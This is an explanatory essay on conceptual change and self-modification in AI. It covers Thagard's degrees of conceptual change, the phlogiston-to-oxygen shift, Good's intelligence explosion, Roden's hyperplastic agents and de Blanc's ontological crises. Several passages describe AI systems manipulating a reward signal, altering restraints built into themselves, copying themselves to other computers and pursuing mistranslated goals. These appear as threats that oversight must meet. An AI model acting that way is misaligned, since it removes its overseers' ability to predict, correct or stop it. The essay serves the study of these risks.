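# Conceptual change and self-modification in advanced AI

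## Concepts, internal representations and self-modification

Conceptual change is a change in the concepts a mind or system has, or in how those concepts fit together. It differs from an ordinary change of mind, in which someone forms a new belief using concepts they already have. Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own instructions, code, parameters or goals, or builds a successor that differs in these. Both subjects bear on whether an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system could quickly revise the concepts it thinks with, perhaps by reading and rewriting its own internals, which no human can do.

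The answer matters for safety because people use human concepts both to give AI systems goals and to check their behaviour. The instruction "Do not deceive the user", for example, depends on what counts as deceiving and who counts as the user. If a system came to categorise the world quite differently, it would be unclear what such an instruction meant. People might still be able to instruct and inspect a system that rewrote its own code every day, provided its concepts stayed roughly the same. It is therefore important to distinguish conceptual changes from the many other changes that AI systems go through.

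### What a concept is

A concept is a way of sorting things, which a mind or system uses to recognise, reason and plan. Somebody with the concept of a whale can pick one out in a photograph, infer that it breathes air, and plan a boat trip for a month when whales are nearby. Philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on what concepts are. In *Conceptual Change*, Gouvêa and Brigandt find only loose agreement that concepts make certain mental functions possible. They add that scholars can study how people use a particular concept without first choosing a general theory of concepts. The same approach works for studying how machines use concepts.

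An older view defined each concept by a list of properties. A horse, for example, was anything with four legs, solid hooves, and a flowing mane and tail. Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected this view in his later philosophy, as Arabatzis and Kindi recount in *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science*. He held that people learn a word from examples of its use, which resemble one another in overlapping ways but need not all share any one feature. Neural networks, which also learn mostly from examples, fit Wittgenstein's view much better than the older one.

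Concepts also save effort. The British statistician I. J. Good made this central to his account of meaning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph he finished in 1964. On this account, sorting things into concepts also means deciding which differences to ignore. A listener matches a noisy stretch of sound to a word, then keeps the word and forgets the sound. Similarly, people often remember for years what a text meant but seldom remember its wording.

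### How a neural network holds one

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, contains stored numbers called weights that determine how it behaves, and nothing that looks like a dictionary entry. A large model has many billions of weights. Training normally sets them by running the network on many examples, measuring the error each time, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

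When a user then types a sentence, the network turns it into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W and b are weights, f is a simple non-linear function (for instance, one that replaces every negative number with zero), and h is the list that goes on to the next layer. The numbers in h are activations, or hidden states. They exist only while the network processes that input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

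An internal representation is a pattern of numbers inside the network that stands for something, such as a word, a place or a property. The pattern is often a direction. A list h of several thousand activations marks a point in a space with as many dimensions, and sentences about whales may push that point along some direction v while other sentences do not. The dot product v·h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, then measures how strongly "whale" is present, and later layers can use it. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many such directions, so no single number in the network represents "whale".

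Researchers look for these directions by training a small classifier, or probe, on the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by adding v to the activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether the output changes as expected. A representation counts as a concept only if the system uses it to recognise, reason or plan.

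### Changing a belief and changing a concept

Learning that whales live in the Arctic Ocean adds a belief about whales, while learning that they are not fish means reclassifying them and changing many inferences about their breathing, blood and offspring. The philosopher Paul Thagard (1990) argued that changes of the second kind involve more than belief revision, and that conceptual change comes in degrees. His 1992 book *Conceptual Revolutions* ranked those degrees.

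Thagard pictured a person's concepts as nodes in a web. Some links between nodes mean "is a kind of", some mean "is a part of", and some express general rules, such as "canaries are yellow". Others link an individual, such as Tweety, to a concept. In *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) rank the possible changes to such a web from mildest to most radical. They merge two grades of rule that Thagard distinguished.

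| Degree of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale |
| Adding a rule | Whales eat sardines |
| Adding a part | Whales have spleens |
| Adding a kind relation | A dolphin is a kind of whale |
| Adding a concept | "Narwhal", or "sound wave" |
| Collapsing a distinction | Darwin gives up an earlier line between species and varieties |
| Reorganising a hierarchy | Darwin moves humans into the animal branch |
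| Switching the tree | Darwin classifies living things by evolution instead of by form |

Thagard claimed that logicians' theories of belief revision could handle only the addition of instances and rules. Those theories add or remove sentences one at a time, whereas more radical changes rearrange the whole web of concepts at once. In response, Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal system that revises the web itself and requires every concept to have a single path to the top of its hierarchy. Adding "a whale is a kind of mammal" to a web that already holds "a whale is a kind of fish" gives the whale two separate paths, so one of the links must be removed. Their system reproduces every degree in the table except switching the tree, which changes how people interpret the hierarchy from outside. The result supports Thagard's main point, since the logic worked only once it operated on concepts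 rather than beliefs.

Eighteenth-century chemistry went through nearly the whole range within a generation. In Georg Ernst Stahl's theory, combustible things and metals contained phlogiston, the principle of flammability, and a metal that burned or rusted gave its phlogiston off:

metal → calx + phlogiston

Antoine Lavoisier's theory had the metal take something in:

metal + oxygen → metal oxide (+ caloric, a supposed fluid of heat)

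This change involved more than reversing one belief, as the historian and philosopher of science Nicholas Best explains in *Principles, elements and substances*, a 2012 essay in the journal *Mètode*. Stahl's followers thought the calx, or ore, was a simple substance and the metal was a compound. Afterwards, chemists classified the metal as simple and the ore as a compound. Water, considered an element since Aristotle, became a compound of two gases. Lavoisier also came close to switching the tree when he changed what chemists meant by an element, from a hidden principle that gives bodies their properties to a tangible substance that nobody had yet managed to break down.

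The word "oxygen" is a harder case. Lavoisier thought oxygen was the source of acidity and linked it to caloric, and modern chemists reject both ideas. Best concludes that Lavoisier and modern chemists may still be referring to the same substance, because Lavoisier gave the name to something people could isolate and point to, which nobody ever did with phlogiston. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who made conceptual change a central topic in the philosophy of science in the 1960s, held that older scientific concepts and their descendants refer to completely different things. Carl Hempel asked how anyone could tell whether a new theory introduces new concepts or states new laws using the old ones. Arabatzis and Kindi report that he thought a satisfactory answer needed a better account of sameness of meaning than anyone had. The boundary between belief and concept is therefore unclear in some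 cases, though hardly for the metals and their ores.

### How people change their concepts

People change their concepts slowly. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* quotes, as the usual picture, Thagard's dating of the start of Lavoisier's new views to 1772 and the conversion of the vast majority of chemists to 1789. By that dating, the change took seventeen years, even among experts who were mostly arguing about this question. To help persuade them, Lavoisier split water into hydrogen and oxygen and then recombined the gases, which was meant to put the conclusion beyond dispute. He and his allies also reformed the naming of substances, and he wrote a textbook. Children also take years to make similar changes, such as working out what counts as alive.

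All of these methods work from the outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put the limitation in terms of what people can observe in themselves. They can remember a birthday party and cannot remember the hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles memory, storing it. They can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. Nor can they inspect what he called concept kernels, the inner form in which a mind holds a category, or deliberately adjust them. Someone who wants a new concept has to find examples, argue, practise, and wait for the brain to change. (Whether some concepts lie beyond human learning altogether is a separate question.)

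A neural network's weights are stored in a file, and a program can read or overwrite any of them. But changing the network's concept of a whale also requires knowing which of the billions of weights affect it, and the file does not label them.

### The levels at which an AI can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an AI agent as a model together with a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. They find that updates to the model's weights are slower and produce more stable, lasting gains, while updates to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse. A finer division than this is useful for asking who is responsible for a change.

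| Level | What changes | Who makes the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model is processing now | The user, tools that return results, and the model itself with each word it writes | Until the session ends or the text drops out |
| Prompt and memory | Standing instructions and saved notes | Developers and users, or an agent that can write its own notes | Until someone edits or deletes them |
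| Surrounding code | Tools, and the program that decides when to call the model | Engineers, or an agent that can edit its own code | Until the next edit; the old version is easy to restore |
| Weights | The network's stored numbers | Usually the developer, through training; an agent only if it can start a training run or alter the file | Indefinitely, in every copy that loads them |
| Successor model | A new network, perhaps of a different design | The developer's staff, with whatever share of the work they hand to existing models | As long as anyone runs it; the old model may run alongside |

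People make many of the changes at these levels, so those changes are not self-modification. Ren and colleagues count an update as self-improvement only when the system itself brings it about. They also exclude early learning programs such as Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers player, which improved with experience while its learning procedure stayed fixed.

None of the levels has a fixed connection with concepts. Further training can shift billions of weights and shorten a model's answers without changing how it classifies things. It can also teach the model who won last month's election, which is a new belief about a kind of event the model already had a concept of. A user can add a concept without changing any weights, for example by defining a "blick" as any mammal that lives in fresh water. The model can then use that distinction for the rest of the session, though the addition is modest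 because it combines concepts the model already had.

A change in a system counts as conceptual if it then draws new distinctions, groups things differently, or refers to different things. A repaired fault or a higher score does not count by itself. Suppose an image classifier goes from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy at telling whales from fish. It makes fewer mistakes but uses the same two categories as before. If it began to separate toothed whales from baleen whales, and a larger system used that distinction to predict what each animal eats, that would be conceptual change even if its accuracy stayed the same.

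This standard is somewhat stricter than Thagard's, which counts learning that whales have spleens as conceptual change even though it does not alter the concept's boundary. The standard is weakest on questions of reference. The dispute over Lavoisier's oxygen shows that two parties can agree on every observable fact about a word's use and still disagree about whether it now refers to something different.

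### From Turing's instruction tables to seed AI

The idea of a machine that alters itself is about as old as the electronic computer. On 20 February 1947, Alan Turing gave a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, which had not yet been built. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life, calls it the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing asked his audience to imagine programs, then called "instruction tables", that could occasionally modify themselves. He said that after a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, but the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its makers had wanted, only more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

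Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He said that letting it alter its own instructions provided a mechanism for this, "but this of course does not get us very far". In his view, no human adds very much to the body of knowledge, so there was no reason to expect more of a machine. He also thought the machine would need contact with people to adapt to their standards.

Good supplied the idea of a runaway process, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His 1964 monograph gave the argument its familiar form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.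 The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he thought its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning. With the right settings and proper connections to the machine's senses and limbs, the network would largely learn meaning on its own, through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Ultraintelligent machines would design later generations, and he declined to guess on what principles.

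By the early 1980s Douglas Lenat had written programs that did some of this on a small scale. His Automated Mathematician used rules of thumb to propose and assess new mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite those rules. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on self-improving programs and a co-author of the Ren and colleagues survey, objected that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

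Yudkowsky's 2002 paper combined these ideas in a "seed AI", which its makers would design for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The new element is self-understanding, which neither Turing's tables nor Good's machines required. Yudkowsky wrote that one advantage such a mind might have over people is the ability to perceive and manipulate its own lower-level processes. He also suggested that it might use its full intelligence to form and encode its own concept kernels. It would then be changing its concepts by working directly on its own internal processes, which chemists in Lavoisier's day could not do.

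Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, where knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace while the brains producing it have stayed essentially the same. In a seed AI, each improvement could also make the AI better at improving itself. He did not think this guaranteed exponential growth, and he warned against relying on it to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one. He expected that a young seed AI would have to start by improving small parts of itself for which its programmers had supplied a simple measure of success.

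## The argument that a fully self-modifying AI could not be understood

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), the philosopher David Roden considered an agent that can change anything about itself, the extreme case of the process Yudkowsky described. He argued that people could not understand such an agent the way they understand one another, and that it could not understand itself that way either.

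People mostly explain and predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, they might say that a woman picked up an umbrella because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. They call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a statement, such as "it is raining".

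Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing its agency or its ability to keep making such changes. In his example, the taste of milk brings back an agent's unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to weaken that association, but a hyperplastic agent could find the circuits that hold the memories and change the connections so that milk no longer sets them off. It could alter any of its beliefs or values in the same way. Roden got the idea from *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 essay by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, though a hyperplastic agent need not be a computer.

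The milk edit removes an association but leaves the agent's concept of milk unchanged. The argument doesn't require the agent to gain new concepts, but it does require a theory of how minds relate to matter, which Roden takes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson.

### Physical events without mental laws

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), began with three claims that seem to conflict:

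1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. Somebody's perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink the battleship *Bismarck*.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. A strict law has no exceptions that it does not itself state.
3. No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

Suppose a ship comes into view and causes a sailor to believe that a ship is approaching. The second claim requires a strict law that covers what happened, but the third rules out strict laws about beliefs. Davidson's answer was that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. The sailor's coming to believe something is also an event in the sailor's brain, and a strict law covers that event when it is described in the vocabulary of physics but not when it is described as a belief.

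Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that interacts with the physical world is a physical event. It is anomalous because no strict law connects mental and physical descriptions. With P for a physical description and M for a mental one, he allowed strict laws of the form P₁ → P₂ and ruled out P → M, M → P and M₁ → M₂.

Davidson's reasons concern how people assign beliefs. Suppose someone tries to define, without mental words, what it is for a man to believe there is life on Mars. The definition might be that he makes the sound "yes" when he hears a certain question. But that counts only if he understands English and meant the sound as an answer. Each attempt to fix the definition brings in another mental condition. Davidson concluded that a belief has its content only through its place in a pattern of beliefs, desires and intentions, and that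 people must be ready to revise their account of the pattern as evidence comes in. Physical descriptions are not subject to this requirement.

In Davidson's view, minds still depend on brains. He held that two events alike in every physical respect must also be alike in every mental respect, a relation that philosophers call supervenience.

### Radical interpretation

Davidson also asked how anyone could work out a stranger's thoughts from scratch, a task he called radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains it with an example from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine. A linguist is among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them exclaims "Gavagai!"

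The linguist knows neither what the word means nor what the speaker believes. He might be exclaiming about a rabbit, or he might have mistaken the rabbit for something else. She assumes that he believes roughly what she would believe in his position, and that his beliefs are mostly consistent. Having provisionally settled what he believes, she can work out what the word means and test that meaning against what he says next. If she later learns something about his history that makes a mistake more likely, she can attribute a false belief to him.

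These assumptions are called the principle of charity, a misleading name, since Davidson did not have generosity in mind. He thought that if an interpreter could find no consistent pattern in somebody's behaviour, there would be nothing to interpret.

### Why the agent could not state its own plans

Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent alters itself according to an Agenda, a set of aims that includes staying alive, staying hyperplastic and achieving any other goals it has.

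Roden says that the agent could not reliably act on an Agenda written in terms of beliefs and desires, with items such as "stay honest" or "stop minding the taste of milk". To act on such an item, the agent would have to choose a physical change and work out what its psychology would be afterwards, but according to Roden no laws lead from the physical description to the mental one. The agent would therefore have to state its aims as conditions that it can infer from facts about its physical make-up.

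A hyperplastic agent would have the same problem predicting itself. People can usually assume that they will keep a belief unless they find evidence against it, but on Roden's account a hyperplastic agent could not, because a future edit might remove the belief whatever the evidence. Other hyperplastic agents and humans could not predict it in terms of beliefs and desires either. The principle of charity would not help humans, because it is framed in those terms. Roden claims that folk psychology would be useless to these agents and that they would drop it, not that it would turn out to be false. This would be a conceptual change, because the agent would no longer sort its own states into beliefs and desires.

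The milk example is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. To get rid of the bad memories, the agent has to know which circuits hold them and expect that altering a connection will stop milk from reviving them. That expectation is an inference from a physical change to a mental result. If the agent can rely on it, the agent can rely on at least some inferences of the kind Roden rules out. Otherwise, it can alter the connection but can't predict the effect, which defeats the purpose of the example.

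### Rough rules and frequent edits

Davidson denied only that there are strict laws. He wrote that when one sort of mental event has usually accompanied one sort of physical event, this is often a good reason to expect it to do so again. Steven Yalowitz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, notes that Davidson's theory is consistent with rules that hold other things being equal, such as the rule that people who believe they are pregnant stop smoking. Whole sciences rely on such rules. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, puts the laws of psychology and economics in this class.

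In a later restatement, *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes his assumption as modest. He assumes that mental life depends on the body's physical state but cannot be reduced to it or inferred from it. The claim about inference goes well beyond Davidson, who thought people could infer a good deal about mental life from physical states, if only roughly.

Roden (2015) replies that rough rules work for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant, but a hyperplastic agent's design does not, so a rule that held in one phase may fail in the next. Neural networks provide some support for this argument. A probe that identifies "whale" in one network's activations will generally fail on a separately trained network, where the same direction represents something else or nothing.

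But a hyperplastic agent is defined only by what it is able to change. Humans can also lose beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a stroke or a blow to the head. Yalowitz explains that Davidson used this fact to argue that psychology has no strict laws of its own, since a bodily injury can always upset a psychological prediction. People can still predict one another because such injuries are rare. Roden's argument works only if self-edits are common or have wide effects.

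A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance that one edit breaks some useful rule about the agent, and treat the edits as independent. The rule then survives n edits with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the rule has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred edits and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand. If p is 0.01 per cent, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. These values of p are invented. The real value depends on how a particular agent works and what it wants, so no theory of mind and matter could supply it.

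An agent might well want to leave most of itself alone. Omohundro lists goal preservation among the drives of rational systems. Roden could answer that a hyperplastic agent cannot aim to preserve its values, because it cannot describe them in terms that would guide its edits. But his argument is supposed to prove that the agent cannot do this, so he cannot assume it to show that the agent would edit itself freely.

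Davidson's account of belief gives Roden better support. If each belief gets its content from its place in the whole pattern of beliefs, a small edit could alter beliefs that the agent meant to keep. Even a cautious agent that seldom changed itself might then get unexpected results. How far such effects would spread again depends on the particular agent.

The claim about human interpreters also does not follow from the claim about physical edits. The linguist who heard "Gavagai!" never looked inside anyone's head. Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* describes a similar idea, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer predicts what a system will do by attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its nature and surroundings, and assumes nothing about its internal machinery. This kind of interpretation does not rely on laws connecting mind and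 matter, so their absence would not prevent it.

An interpreter can start again after each edit. Davidson thought that interpretation properly concerns one speaker over a given stretch of time. On this view, self-modification limits how long an interpretation stays accurate. If an agent rewrote itself once a month, people might understand it for most of the month, but if it rewrote itself many times a second, they would never catch up. Both agents fit Roden's definition of a hyperplastic agent, but his conclusion that such agents would be "radically uninterpretable" holds only for the second.

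### Trying an edit on a copy

An agent that cannot calculate what an edit will do might still find out by experiment. It could copy itself, apply the edit to the copy, observe and question the edited copy, and then decide whether to make the same edit to itself. Software is well suited to this because it can be copied exactly.

On Davidson's theory, physical duplicates cannot differ mentally. So if the original is edited in the same way as the copy, from the same state, it will end up with the psychology that the copy had. The agent can reach this conclusion from one observed case and an exact match, without a general law.

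The method has limits. The copy matches the original only for a moment, because the two then have different experiences. Davidson also came to believe that the content of a thought depends partly on what causes it, so a copy in a test environment and an original in the outside world may not be thinking about quite the same things. The agent has to interpret the copy, which takes time and may go wrong if the edit was drastic. The copy can also edit itself, so a week-long test would reveal little about what it would turn itself into over a year.

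Roden touched on this possibility in a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, which said that nobody could foresee the emergence of radically new kinds of agent without running simulations so powerful that they might themselves produce such agents. This worry applies literally to an AI, since a running copy of a dangerous agent is also dangerous. That is a reason to contain the test, not to think it would yield no information. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), Roden accepted that once people have observed a new phenomenon of this sort, they can predict further cases from the causes that produced it. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn from its copies.

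### If Davidson is wrong about mental laws

Roden assumes, without defending it, that anomalous monism is right or that somebody can repair it, and asks what follows. Davidson was fairly cautious too, and wrote that nothing he could say for the irreducibility of the mental "deserves to be called a proof".

Yalowitz reviews the main arguments that no strict laws can connect mind and matter, and finds problems with each. Some of them start from holism, the idea that mental states make sense only as parts of a whole pattern. But measurement is also holistic. Davidson's own example was length, which physics has laws about even though nobody can assign lengths to objects unless "longer than" behaves consistently across all of them, so that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, a is longer than c.

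Other arguments start from the idea that several interpretations of a person may fit the evidence equally well. Yalowitz replies that there could be several laws, one for each interpretation. The philosopher William Child pointed out that a psychological rule needs an enormous amount of context before it yields a prediction. But a complete law about when a struck match will light would also need an enormous list of conditions, and matches still obey the laws of physics.

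If strict mental laws existed, Roden's first inference would fail, since an agent that knew them could in principle calculate the psychological effect of an edit. It might still be unable to do so in practice, because the laws might involve billions of variables. Similarly, forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

Davidson's theory therefore matters less to the conclusion than Roden's presentation suggests. An agent could be unpredictable even if there were strict mental laws, because they might be too complicated to use, and it could be quite predictable without such laws if rough rules held up or if it could test its edits. The practical questions are how well an agent can read its own internals, how often it changes them, and how far the effects spread.

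### The disconnection thesis

Hyperplasticity is an extreme case within Roden's broader theory of "posthumans", his term for powerful nonhuman agents that arise from human technology. He describes humans and their technology as a single system, the Wide Human, which includes people, pets, phones and toothbrushes. Each part depends on the system and contributes to it. Under his disconnection thesis, a thing becomes posthuman when technical change enables it to leave that system and function independently, or when it descends from something that did so.

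The thesis does not specify how posthumans would think. It would apply equally to an AI that had thoroughly human concepts and ran its own power stations and factories. Being hard to understand might be one cause of disconnection, but it is not part of the definition.

In 2013 Roden rejected the idea that humans could not, even in principle, understand posthumans. He argued that humans have no fixed essence, and so no fixed limit on what technology could help them understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways. The 2015 paper is compatible with this view because it concludes only that people could not understand hyperplastic agents without giving up the framework they now use to understand themselves. Both papers leave open the possibility that people could understand such agents in some other framework. Davidson's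 argument against untranslatable conceptual schemes is an obvious objection to any talk of alien minds. In the 2011 abstract, Roden replied that it shows at most that somebody, not necessarily a human, could interpret posthumans.

By 2018 Roden was describing hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may not be achievable in a world like ours. He said he had introduced it to show how parochial human ideas of agency might be, not to prove anything. He also raised a difficulty for his own definition, which requires the agent to remain an agent through all its changes. It is unclear in what sense it would still be an agent if nobody could recognise it as one. His minimal standard elsewhere is that an agent maintains itself, but a hyperplastic agent need keep nothing constant except its ability to change. Either agency extends beyond anything people could recognise, or hyperplastic agents are not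 agents. Roden leaves the matter unresolved, though the answer would make little difference to anyone trying to switch off a system that is copying itself to other computers.

Roden uses the disconnection thesis to argue that people who want to judge posthumans have an interest in creating or becoming them, since nobody can judge what posthumans would be like before they exist. He considers the objection that a bad disconnection could be disastrous, and replies that evidence of the danger would appear only once the technology was nearly ready. That seems a weak reason to go ahead, because learning about the harm at the last moment is a drawback of the plan if the harm might be irreversible.

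### What would follow for safety

If the full argument held, people would lose several of the ordinary ways they decide whether to trust someone. Suppose a hyperplastic AI explained that it deleted a file because it believed the file was a duplicate. The explanation would describe only that deletion. It would not help people predict what the AI would do with the next duplicate, as the same explanation from a human colleague would.

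Promises would be less reliable, because a promise is useful when the intention behind it tends to last, or when the person who made it will later see a reason to keep it. A hyperplastic AI could sincerely promise to leave a database alone, then lose that intention the next day as a side effect of an edit made for some other purpose. A perfect lie detector would not help, because the AI was sincere when it promised. A published statement of the AI's values, or a test of those values before release, would have the same weakness.

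Having other AI systems do the supervision would not solve the problem if they were hyperplastic too. In Roden's account, neither humans nor other hyperplastic agents can predict a hyperplastic agent in terms of beliefs and desires. A well-meaning AI also could not check that its next version would still care about human welfare if "care about human welfare" cannot be translated into facts about code and circuits.

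People would have to rely on rules stated in physical or computational terms, such as which computers the system may use, how much power it may draw, and which files it may open. These rules are easier to verify, but they leave out most of what people want from an AI. Nobody knows how to define deception, consent or cruelty as a condition on a network's weights.

The weaker conclusion, that an interpretation stays accurate only until the next substantial edit, calls for less drastic measures. Developers could limit how often a system changes itself, record each change, and repeat their tests afterwards. They would need to keep the limits and the records out of the system's reach, because a system that can alter any part of itself can also alter any restraint built into it.

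## The argument that new concepts can leave an AI's goals undefined

An AI may lose its goal without rewriting itself, just by learning that the world contains different things from the ones its goal refers to. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in its model of the world, and the crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model that lacks something its goal refers to.

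De Blanc assumed that the goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where P(s | a) is the chance that action a leads to state s, and the sum runs over all the states. New beliefs change only the probabilities. If a robot whose job is to keep a room at 20 degrees learns that the room is at 17, U works as before. But de Blanc imagined an agent whose goal depended on temperature, and so on the movement of atoms, and which then replaced its classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. It could now predict the future better than before, but it would have no way to rank the futures it predicted.

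A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and the channel stays the same whatever AIXI believes about physics. De Blanc rejected this solution. He argued that people build agents to change the world, and that the agent may find ways to manipulate a reward signal, which is only a stand-in for those changes.

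### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc worked with very small models in which the agent is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, it moves to another state with a probability given by a table Tˣ. It then gets a sensor reading, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

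To translate the goal, he looked for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain. For each new state j, it gives the probability φ(i, j) that j corresponds to old state i. The new state's utility is then an average of the old ones:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) × U₀(i)

Many maps are possible, so de Blanc needed a way to choose. He wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, and he wanted two nearly identical models to produce a map that nearly pairs each state with its twin. So he added a second map from old states to new ones, which he wrote φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and required each model to simulate the other as closely as possible:

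φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first formula, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of action x, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The second line applies the same condition to the sensor readings. De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the true probability and q the approximation. It is zero when the two agree and infinite if q assigns zero probability to something that can happen. A program then searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

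He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
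| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated goal is U₁ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

This is an easy case, because the agent can see the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0) and send the agent to the new fourth cell. That cell is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" but not if they meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both phrases describe the same cell in a four-cell corridor, so the designer had not needed to specify which one they meant.

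De Blanc offered the method as a starting point. He called it ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. He observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell of the five comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

### Two reasonable maps that lead to different choices

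The Bayesian Investor blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers on this subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The preferred resolution is less obvious in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

A hospital AI has the goal of keeping patients alive. Its old model has two states, alive (utility 1) and dead (utility 0), and its only sensor is a heart monitor. The hospital then buys ventilators, which can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. The AI's new model needs a third state for such patients. One map from the new states to the old ones counts a patient as alive if the heart is beating, and the other if the brain is working.

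| Outcome | Utility, heart map | Utility, brain map | Chance with treatment A | Chance with treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers | 1 | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Heart beats, brain has stopped | 1 | 0 | 45% | 0% |
| Heart has stopped | 0 | 0 | 5% | 30% |

Under the heart map, treatment A has an expected utility of 0.95 and treatment B has 0.70, so the AI chooses A. Under the brain map, A drops to 0.50 while B stays at 0.70, so the AI chooses B. Both maps fit every case from before ventilators arrived, when hearts and brains stopped together. A compromise between the maps still requires a choice, because if a ventilated patient counts as alive to degree m, treatment A is worth 0.5 + 0.45m, and the AI switches from B to A once m passes 0.44.

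De Blanc's criterion favours the heart map here. The monitor beeps for a ventilated patient, but a map that classified the patient as dead would predict a flat line, so the mismatch would be infinite. However, this result depends on the kind of sensor the engineers happened to install, not on why anyone wanted the patients alive.

### Agents that never translate their goals

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) described a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics. The program then crashes because the utility function takes a list of objects as input and is given a list of particles.

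A crash is a fairly safe outcome. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a worse one. Designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they give the AI a model that can represent only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei, the AI cannot accept the obvious explanation, and the simplest one its model allows is that it lives inside a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, that is simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it believes is outside the computer, and its effects on the real universe are hard to predict.

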